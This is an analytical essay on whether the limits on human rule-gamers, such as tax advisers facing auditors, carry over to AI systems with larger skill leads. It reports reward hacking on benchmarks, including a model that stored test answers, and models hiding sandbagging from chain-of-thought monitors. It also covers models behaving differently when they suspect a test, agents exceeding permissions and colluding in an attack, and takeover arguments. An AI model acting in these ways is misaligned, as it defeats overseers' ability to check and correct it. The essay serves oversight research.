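The gain was bigger in a test of following detailed instructions, where another pair of models went from 61.6% to 72.1%. Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt, since the model without a critic answered only once, and even the critiques that Jin and colleagues selected as the worst left the model well ahead of its score without any. The stronger model was also trying to answer correctly, so it had good reason to use helpful advice. A tax adviser who received an official's comments on her scheme would instead use them to make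 the scheme harder to challenge.

### Do more capable systems game more?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming in 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The AI system can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, without adding any requirements beyond the instructions. The reward-hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, so a system that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points.

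Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam did better on the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, though even the strongest still had a gap. This suggests that gaming declines as systems become more capable.

But most of the gap comes from programs whose parts work separately but fail when combined, not from anything like a clever tax scheme. Weaker models write more of these programs because they are weaker programmers. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, a system was supposed to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. The system instead stored the expected results of the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

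Earlier in the same run, the system had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software overseeing the run discarded it in favour of the fake, because it could compare only the scores on the visible tests.

Gaps were larger on longer tasks. Among the worst results, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. It never exceeded 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 for some over 25,000. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty and explains about a fifth of the variation.

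Better tests didn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues let the systems see tests of combined features, the gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points. More visible tests seem to help only when a system could do the job properly but had no reason to.

Training can also change how often a model games its tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite the Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in May 2026, in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9% between two related models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it may teach the model both to solve harder problems and to take whatever route scores well. The comparison can't separate these two effects. In Countdown-Code, which they also cite, cheating in just 1% of the earlier training examples was enough to prime a model for severe gaming later.

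All these rates depend on spotting the gaming. According to Zhao and colleagues, EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark that lets models tamper with their tests, found that AI judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did. But AI judges also miss a good deal of it, and in a third benchmark, TRACE, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. If stronger models are better at concealing their gaming, they will look more honest than they are.

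METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than other public models, point the other way from SpecBench. The two results can both be right. Suppose a model games a task only if it can't do the work honestly, finds a shortcut and is willing to use it. If a is its chance of succeeding honestly, b its chance of finding a shortcut and c its willingness to take one, the share of tasks it games is

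(1 − a) × b × c

The next table uses invented numbers, with both models always willing (c = 1).

| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | a = 50%, b = 20%: games 10% | a = 95%, b = 80%: games 4% |
| Hard | a = 5%, b = 5%: games about 5% | a = 30%, b = 60%: games 42% |

The weaker model's share on the hard task is 95% × 5%, or just under 5%. It rarely games that task because it rarely finds a shortcut, while the stronger model usually finds one and often needs it. On the easy task the stronger model games less, because it can usually do the work without a shortcut. Training that rewards results could also raise c.

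In SpecBench every model faced the same tasks, but in ordinary use people give stronger models harder work. Gaming could therefore decline on any fixed set of tasks and still become more common in practice. Testing this would require giving each model tasks equally far beyond its own ability and varying the training separately, which none of these studies does.

### How small the gaps were

Stockfish leads Magnus Carlsen by 988 points, more than three times the gap between the weakest and strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested. The two scales aren't the same, but chess, where machines have far surpassed people, gives some idea of how large a lead can become.

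It is hard to predict what happens at large skill gaps from results at small ones. Suppose the gamer and overseer have even odds when their general ability is equal, but we don't know whether the gamer's skill at the game rises by 0.3 or 0.7 points for each extra point of general ability. At a lead of 274 points in general ability, the overseer's chance of winning is 38% in the first case and 25% in the second, and a modest experiment could easily fail to distinguish the two. At a lead of 1,000 points, the chance is 15% in the first case and under 2% in the second.

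The other experiments also tested relatively small gaps. The widest in Zhou and colleagues' test of deception was between a judge with 7 billion parameters and an agent with 72 billion, from the same model family. By contrast, the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to automate all of AI research in 2027, and human reviewers will be no more capable then than they are now.

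Researchers can't easily test gaps of that size, because they have to know the right answer to score the overseer. In a game, or with a good set of hidden tests, anyone can see the outcome. But in most other work somebody has to be able to judge the gamer's output, so experiments can't use a gamer that is far ahead of everyone. METR's time-horizon measurements reach a limit for a similar reason.

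These experiments also mainly vary the depth of the skill gap. The overseer usually faces one gamer at a time and can read everything it needs, but in practice the widest gap is already in how many gamers each overseer faces. If 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic runs on one platform, each fabricated one result a day, a checker that caught 95% of the fabrications would still miss 1,500 a day.

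## Can overseers close the gap by using AI themselves?

A tax adviser who uses AI to design schemes may face a tax official who uses AI to find them. If so, the skill gap should be measured between the adviser and the official when both are using their AI tools.

In the Elo rating system, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If an adviser leads an official by 100 points and AI adds 600 points to each of them, the official still wins 36% of the time. AI might even narrow the gap, since an official with three years' experience probably has more to gain from a good assistant than an adviser with twenty. If AI added 600 points to the official and only 500 to the adviser, their ratings would be equal.

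Overseers can use AI too, which is a good reply to anyone who compares tomorrow's AI with today's officials, but it depends on several conditions. One is that the official's AI must be about as good as the adviser's. Suppose AI improves at tax work by 20 Elo points a month (an invented rate), and the tax authority gets each new model a year after the advisers do. Even if the two sides are otherwise equal, the authority is always 240 points behind and wins about 20% of the time.

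The tax authority must also be able to pay for enough AI. A client who could save $100 million might spend $100,000 on AI work for one return. To spend as much on each of the 334,686 large-partnership returns for 2023, the IRS would need over $33 billion. Congress granted it $79.4 billion in extra funding in 2022 but has since cut this to about $26 billion, which would not cover one year of that spending. But the IRS doesn't have to match every client's spending, because once its AI has worked out how a scheme works, it can look for the same scheme in every return.

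Finally, the official has to be able to trust the AI's reports and have the authority and staff to act on them. The IRS found hundreds of unexplained discrepancies in partnerships' balance sheets but audited none of them, and a more capable AI would not have changed that.

### How the IRS chooses partnerships to audit

The IRS already uses AI to help choose large partnerships for audit. TIGTA describes how the IRS chose the 82 returns for tax year 2021. Specialists identified the kinds of transactions they considered risky, and the IRS used these to build a machine-learning model. The model analysed 282,884 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets and selected 1,617 of the largest. Staff narrowed those to 150 from a range of industries and chose 78 to audit. They later added four partnerships that had taken part in related transactions.

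The IRS thus chose about one in 3,450 of the returns the model had analysed for audit. Most of the 82 audits were still unfinished at the end of 2025, and nearly all the closed ones had ended without a change to the return. So far there is no sign that the model selects returns better than people did, though it is too early to conclude that it selected badly. A model built around transactions that specialists already consider risky may also miss a scheme they have never seen.

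The IRS ran the model only once for that year, partly because it had too few people to review and audit the selected returns. That run missed 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. A partnership whose accounting year ends in June could lawfully file as late as 15 March, so it could avoid this review by waiting until after February to file, which takes no skill in tax law or AI. The IRS has agreed to run the selection several times a year.

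The main limit on audits is the number of examiners, and better selection of returns would not remove it. Before Congress cut its funding, the IRS hoped to audit 1% of large partnerships for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 returns. At the 345 hours per audit that GAO found, these audits would occupy about 900 examiners full-time. GAO's figure comes from much larger partnerships, so the true number is probably lower. AI could halve the number of examiners needed by doing half of their work, but not by only choosing which returns to audit.

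### When people can't read everything

Software companies have gone further in letting AI do the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's accepted code changes per month. The company put no limit on developers' use of AI tools. By April 2026 it had roughly reached the target, and it had labeled about 90% of changes as attributable to AI.

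A colleague normally reviews each change before it becomes part of the product. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
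| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages understate the shift, because there were about 310 changes by the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99, while the number with a reviewer's comment rose from roughly 39 to 65. People did more careful reviewing in total, but far more code went in without it.

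The company accepted about the same share of changes as before. As He and colleagues point out, this is weak evidence of quality because the review itself had changed. The acceptance rate can stay level while quality falls if reviewers check less carefully.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are more informative, because developers often have to remove faulty code. Their share of all changes fell slightly, although each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert only the faults they notice. Code that passes its tests without doing its job, or that contains an undiscovered security hole, stays in the product and doesn't affect the revert rate. He and colleagues also warn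 that the company may have used AI more for safer changes.

AI doesn't seem to make each change quicker for people to review. After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may take different forms in different places.

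AI reviewers may not close the gap. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded teams may have been the first to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. One company, StrongDM, has gone further than adding AI reviewers and tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

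To see how much AI would have to take over, suppose the volume of work grows v times, the number of reviewers grows r times, and AI fully handles a share c of the checking. Each reviewer's load then changes by a factor of

v(1 − c)/r

If the volume of changes grows by a factor of v and the number of reviewers by a factor of r, each reviewer's load stays the same only if AI completely takes over a share c = 1 − r/v of the checking. At the company in He and colleagues' study, where v was 3.1 and r was 1.5, that share would have had to be 52%. If the volume grew tenfold with the same number of reviewers, it would have to be 90%. Changes that a person also reviews don't count towards c, and both AI and a person reviewed at least half of all changes at this company.

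### Proofs that a machine can check

AI can fully take over a check only if people can trust the result without reading the work, which is easiest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote most of the manuscripts. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, on average.

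Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody has to follow those arguments to know that they are valid, but specialists have to read the rest. If each group has one main result and each result takes a specialist a week to check, the remaining 216 or so would take one person over four years.

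Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after publication and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

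Outside mathematicians had to judge this work without access to the model that produced it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the best-known results, which it called "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the model found a real fault or failed to follow a correct proof. A Lean proof avoids this problem because the program that checks it can be far less capable than the system that found it.

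An AI's confidence in its answer can't replace such a check. First Proof, a test from February 2026, consisted of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently gave the organisers proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

Formal checking need not take very long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier release of ten results, says the company helped formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.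 OpenAI could have held back the October results until their proofs had been formalised too. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the title claims. For example, nobody has published an accepted proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone adds the condition that the number must also be less than 2, the claim becomes trivially true because no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The trick is obvious here but could be hard to spot in a long set of definitions. A system could therefore get credit for a result it can't prove more easily by tampering with the statement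 than with the proof.

### How much of tax, finance and AI research can machines check?

Nobody seems to have measured whether overseers can close the gap by using AI, but the cases so far suggest where the limits are. A computer can check the arithmetic of a tax return and compare its figures with those on other returns. If someone has translated the relevant law into formal rules, it can also check that each step of a transaction complies with them. But it can't determine from the return whether a loan really took place or why the company wanted it. A program that applied only the literal tax code would probably have approved Project Soy.

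A government could try to turn part of a law's purpose into something a computer can test. For instance, software could flag any series of transactions that leaves a group owning the same assets but owing much less tax. That would catch a sale around a circle of subsidiaries even if nobody had seen the scheme before. It would also flag some honest reorganisations, and advisers would start adding small real changes in ownership to get round the test. People would still have to judge those cases.

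In banking, a computer can compare each bank's default estimates with other banks' estimates and with how many borrowers later defaulted. Researchers exposed the bias in German banks' models this way, and a supervisor could run the same comparison constantly. But some of the evidence is available only after borrowers default. Nobody can prove today that a model will stay accurate in the next crisis, because that depends on how people and markets will behave.

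AI research is just as mixed. A computer can confirm that a program runs faster or that someone else's code reproduces a published result. But deciding whether a new test measures the right thing takes judgement, and METR's staff had to read the tests that AI models designed before rejecting them. An accurate score can also be the result of cheating, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Machines can do much of the checking of calculations and records, which would free people for the remaining work. Skilled gamers have the most room to exploit rules in that work because it involves judging what the facts are and what a rule is for. If overseers can't keep up with it either, they will have to use AI models as judges.

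### A checker with the same blind spots

An AI judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to thousands of exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the exam and the Llama model scored 51%.

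Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one that compares how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions with how often we'd expect this by chance. If the observed share is c_obs and the expected share is c_exp, the similarity is

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy instead match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

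If one of these models checks the other and k is 0, the checker will be wrong on 10% of the questions the other gets wrong. If k is 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5% of all questions, so the checker is wrong on 55% of the questions the other gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, so testing the checker alone would not reveal the problem.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, overseers will rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers become less independent. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and the comparison used multiple-choice questions and involved no attempts to game anything. Goel and colleagues also say they have shown only a correlation.

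One reply is to choose checkers that differ from the system they check. Gorbett and Jana's results support this, since a second model detected errors that the first model's own uncertainty did not reveal. But buying a checker from a different company may not be enough, given the trend that Goel and colleagues found. An overseer would have to measure how often the two models fail on the same cases.

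Overseers can also test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Blair-Stanek and colleagues did something like this when they sabotaged 36 tax schemes, and OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of them viable. Even a checker that finds every planted error may miss others. One that misses 3% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all of 100 planted ones, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, overseers would need to see the checker catch about 3,000 planted errors in a row.

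Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. People can plant only the kinds they can think of, while a far more skilled system may find others. The problem is worse if the checker shares the gamer's aims as well as its blind spots. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined in, and a checker built from the same model might have joined them. Such a checker could report every planted error it recognised as a test and let a real one through. The IRS could test its AI on old tax schemes it understands, but would learn little about how the AI would treat a scheme that nobody at the agency had imagined.

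## Where does the comparison with human institutions stop holding?

Whether a restraint on human rule-gamers would also work on an AI system depends on the kind of advantage the system has over its overseers. For example, a regulator can halt a trader who works thousands of times faster than he does, but he can't judge an argument he can't follow. The table gives a rough judgement for each restraint, based on how it works, since nobody has tested them all against AI.

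| Restraint | Lead in speed only | Lead in number only | Lead in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers can follow a scheme once someone explains it | Holds if they can pause the work | Holds for each scheme, but they can't read them all | Fails unless a machine can check the explanation or the result comes soon |
| Courts | Hold if the harm can wait or be reversed | Hold if one ruling settles many cases | Weaken as judges rely more on the parties' explanations |
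| Crude rules, such as caps | Hold | Hold if the cap covers the total | Hold unless the system can break the cap itself |
| Personal penalties | Weaken, because many more acts come before the penalty | Weaken if nobody can tell which copy acted | Weaken as detection gets rarer |
| Need for many participants | Holds | Fails where copies can replace people | Weakens as the system needs less help |
| Power to change the rules | Weakens as loopholes appear faster | Weakens as loopholes appear faster | Holds while lawmakers can see the harm and decide for themselves |

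### Explanations, courts and caps

An overseer who can pause the work can study a fast system's scheme for as long as necessary, but a large volume of work is harder to deal with. According to Inc. Russia, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that the average OpenAI researcher manages nearly six eight-hour days of AI work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who did nothing but check this work would have about 80 minutes for each eight hours of it. The institute warns that if AI produces more than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

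If an AI's skill is deeper than its overseer's, the overseer may be unable to understand its work at all. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and made a move that expert commentators took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and because a game of Go produces a clear result within hours, the experts soon learned they had been wrong. Anyone can tell a bridge was badly designed after it collapses, but judging the design from the drawings takes much the same skill as producing a good one. A reviewer who can't follow a bank's model may likewise have to wait for a result that comes too late.

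Courts have this problem and others, partly because many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of employees. One agent collects material from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors. The agents might break a website's terms, copy a protected invention or mislead the investors without any person having decided to do so. A court could still work out what happened, but the founder may have intended nothing wrong.

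The economic substance doctrine has two tests: whether a deal changed the taxpayer's economic position, and whether the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than tax. The first should hold up fairly well against AI because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The second may not, because purpose is easier to fake when an AI system can supply a plausible business reason for every step and record it at the time.

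Kolt also expects AI agents to use the courts, for example to enforce contracts. A court that decides 500 cases a year would need 20 years to decide 10,000 claims, unless a few rulings settled most of them. Agents could mislead officials too. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists, among other incidents, one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

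Caps and similar rules should hold up better than anything that relies on judgement when the rule-gamer has deeper expertise than the overseer. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a limit on what it can reach, such as a test environment with no internet connection. But software enforces that limit, and software has flaws. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A system with that skill may be able to break the limit itself, whereas a tax adviser can work around a statute but can't edit it.

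*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this. Companies also have to notice behaviour before they can contain it, and *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept up with what AI can do.

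A cap on developers would avoid some of these difficulties, because it would apply before the system exists. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested that the perplexity of its base models could help people understand progress and control its pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8. A government wouldn't need to understand how models work to forbid companies from training any below a set perplexity. Companies could probably game this limit too, for instance by leaving the base model alone and adding ability in later training.

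### Penalties, accomplices and changes to the law

Fines and prison work on people because people want money and freedom. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not value either by default, and that making them do so could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put its own interests before its employer's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that no one has shown that sanctioning an agent changes what it does next. The law could punish the person responsible instead, but that person can't supervise every act at machine speed.

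*How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful view. A competent agent will avoid behaviour that leads to a penalty, even one that doesn't hurt, as long as the penalty gets in the way of what the agent is trying to achieve. When many copies of an agent exist, it is difficult to penalise the right one, and an agent has no reason to care about a sanction that falls on another. If all the copies share one goal, though, a penalty on any of them may also hinder the wrongdoer's pursuit of that goal.

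*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests penalties of this kind, such as cutting off an agent's network access. It also draws on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and that limited the master's liability for the slave's dealings. An AI agent could be required to keep a similar fund to pay for damage it causes.

The fund would need to be large. Suppose it contains $1 million and the agent could gain $5 million towards its goal by breaking a rule. If the agent can lose only the fund, it gains on average from breaking the rule unless the overseer catches it more than five times in six. An overseer with a one-in-ten chance of catching the agent would need a fund of $45 million.

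Human schemes also fail because someone involved reveals them. A reader commenting on a copy of Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* observes that large corporate conspiracies eventually leak, whereas an AI system has no such trouble coordinating with itself. If 700 people joined a scheme and each had an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it, it would almost certainly leak within a year. If the participants were instead 700 copies of one model that all made the same decision, the chance of a leak would still be 2%.

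The attack on Hugging Face in July shows that this worry is realistic. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel even though they ran in separate closed environments. But about 500 of them did not take part in the attack, so copies don't always act alike. The agents also left investigators a fuller written record than most human conspirators do. A developer could also train some agents to report the others, but it would have to check that they did.

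Changing a rule takes authority more than skill. Provided someone notices that money is missing or that something else has gone wrong, a gamer's deeper skill therefore matters less when changing rules than how fast gamers act or how many there are. But Kolt expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern AI. Legislators who rely on an AI system to tell them what a bill does are no longer fully independent of the gamer.

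### Why corporations are a poor model

Grace argued that corporations are already more capable than individuals and have not ruined the world. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky finds this little comfort because, as he argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, corporations are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than choose its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team at chess over the internet.

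Corporations also think no faster than their members. Hiring more people lets a firm do more work in a year but doesn't let it answer a hard question in a second. Governments benefit from this because they are slow too. Because people run corporations, outsiders can usually foresee the kind of thing a corporation might do and can often think of a better strategy than its current one.

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which correspond roughly to leads in speed, number and depth. Corporations come close only to the collective kind. However many people cooperate, they can't write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. One reader replied that organising ordinary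 minds cleverly enough might produce greater depth, which is possible but hard to test.

Adding people is a poor substitute for greater individual ability. Suppose people's ideas have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a firm always picks the best one. The best idea averages about 131 with ten people, 150 with 100 and 165 with 1,000. Real firms do worse, since colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognise the best idea. An AI system whose ordinary ideas had a quality of 165 would match the thousand people with one typical idea, and it could also run a thousand copies of itself.

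Grace said the argument about AI would have to mention the limits of corporations, and Yudkowsky identifies those limits. But his account also narrows the argument, because it gives much more reason to fear systems with a large lead in speed or depth than a system that resembles a very big firm of ordinary people.

Other critics reply that corporations can't keep getting more capable the way AI can. A corporation employs a small part of humanity, and its staff only partly share its aims, so it can't become more powerful than everybody else. AI developers have a reason to keep building stronger systems, because people want things that current systems can't deliver. Even if the first slightly superhuman systems are harmless, a later one may be strong enough to take control.

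People's defences may also improve. A modern soldier could defeat many medieval ones but cannot take over a country alone, because other people have modern weapons too. A group would also struggle, because plotters find it hard to trust each other. Similarly, people might use some AI systems to restrain others. Success would depend largely on whether the systems restrained each other or worked together, and copies of one model have more in common than soldiers do.

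### Governments as a comparison

If the greatest risks come from the most powerful organisations, governments are a better comparison than corporations. Some governments have seized great power and killed or impoverished many of their own people. Several have built nuclear arsenals and at times seem to have come close to using them. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever.

Corporations have no nuclear weapons partly because governments would not allow it, so their good record is evidence only of how dangerous they are when something stronger stands above them. The strongest governments have nothing above them, and only their own citizens and rival states hold them back. An AI system that could defeat its overseers would be in a similar position, but without the dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers that limits most rulers.

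The record is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 45% (0.99^80). A long run of small tax scandals is better evidence about future small tax scandals than about an event that could happen only once.

### What developers can do that tax officials cannot

The comparison with human gamers is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI developers have more control over a model than a tax official has over a tax adviser. They can give the model the same case a hundred times to see how often it cheats, wiping its memory between attempts. They can also undo the training that taught it to cheat, or switch it off.

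Developers do use these powers. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, relaying an Axios report, says Anthropic undid three days of training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after its researchers found unwanted behaviour. A later internal review found problems in over 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. Anthropic could therefore correct both the model and the training conditions that might have led it to game rules.

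After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If the result is sound, the more capable model was also better behaved. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and it covers one kind of misbehaviour that the company already knew about.

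A test also loses value if the model can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 24% of the episodes examined from real use.

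A model may voice this suspicion and behave the same anyway. But if it cheats less when it suspects a test, test results will understate how often it cheats in real use. Suppose a hypothetical model cheats on 10% of jobs when it suspects nothing and never cheats when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 70% of tests and 15% of real jobs, it will cheat in 3% of tests and 8.5% of real jobs, so the developer will underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of almost three.

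Another advantage is that developers can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, whereas tax officials can't read an adviser's private reasoning. But this advantage is shrinking. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests, Astra hid deliberately poor performance from the monitors, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

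OpenAI adds that it found these failures mostly by instructing Astra to avoid detection, and that it has seen no sign of secret messages in the model's reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is good evidence of improvement if the monitor still detects the same share of misbehaviour. But a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% would also halve the flags, even if behaviour hadn't changed. The flags alone can't show which happened, but Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so a real improvement seems more likely.

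Reading more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute that Exame describes, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified, though OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. In other experiments, monitors that could read the reasoning caught problems they would otherwise have missed.

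Even so, AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as OpenAI builds more intelligent models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports claims from inside AI companies that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning.

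All these powers belong to whoever controls the model. A tax authority that faces a taxpayer's AI adviser can't rerun it, read its reasoning or retrain it, unless the law forces the taxpayer or the developer to help. A developer also can't switch off a model it has released for anyone to download. The comparison with human gamers is therefore too pessimistic about developers who check their own systems, but not necessarily about officials who deal with other people's.

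### A large lead is not always the greatest danger

A system with a huge lead does no harm by gaming if it never games, while one with no lead can do a lot of harm if it games often or if a single failure would be disastrous. Suppose a system does N jobs and games a share g of them, the overseer catches a share p of those, and each one missed costs L. The expected loss is

N × g × (1 − p) × L

The figures below are invented, except that the chance of missing a case follows from the Elo formula. Each system does a million jobs.

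| System | Lead in Elo points | Share of jobs gamed | Chance the overseer misses it | Cost of each miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead but honest | 800 | 1 in a million | 99% | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| No lead, games often | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Small lead, very high stakes | 100 | 1 in a million | 64% | $100 billion | $64 billion |

An overseer that can't reduce AI systems' lead in skill can still reduce the harm by making the systems more honest or keeping them away from decisions where one failure would be catastrophic. However, a system's honesty gets harder to establish as its lead grows, because the overseer has to judge by the cases it catches. A larger lead may also encourage gaming, since the system is less likely to be penalized for it.

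Grace doubts that many goals would give an AI system a reason to seize control. Taking over the world would help people achieve almost any goal, but it is so expensive and difficult that hardly anyone considers it. She imagines very capable systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. In her example, people end up buying too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone never looks like the systems' best strategy. She also notes that income from AI work will probably go to the systems' owners, making it harder for the systems to accumulate power.

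This seems right for a system that would find a takeover nearly as hard as a person would. It becomes less convincing as the system's lead grows, because seizing control gets easier while the benefit stays the same. Grace calls it a quantitative question, and nobody has good numbers for it.

### A gamer that can disable enforcement

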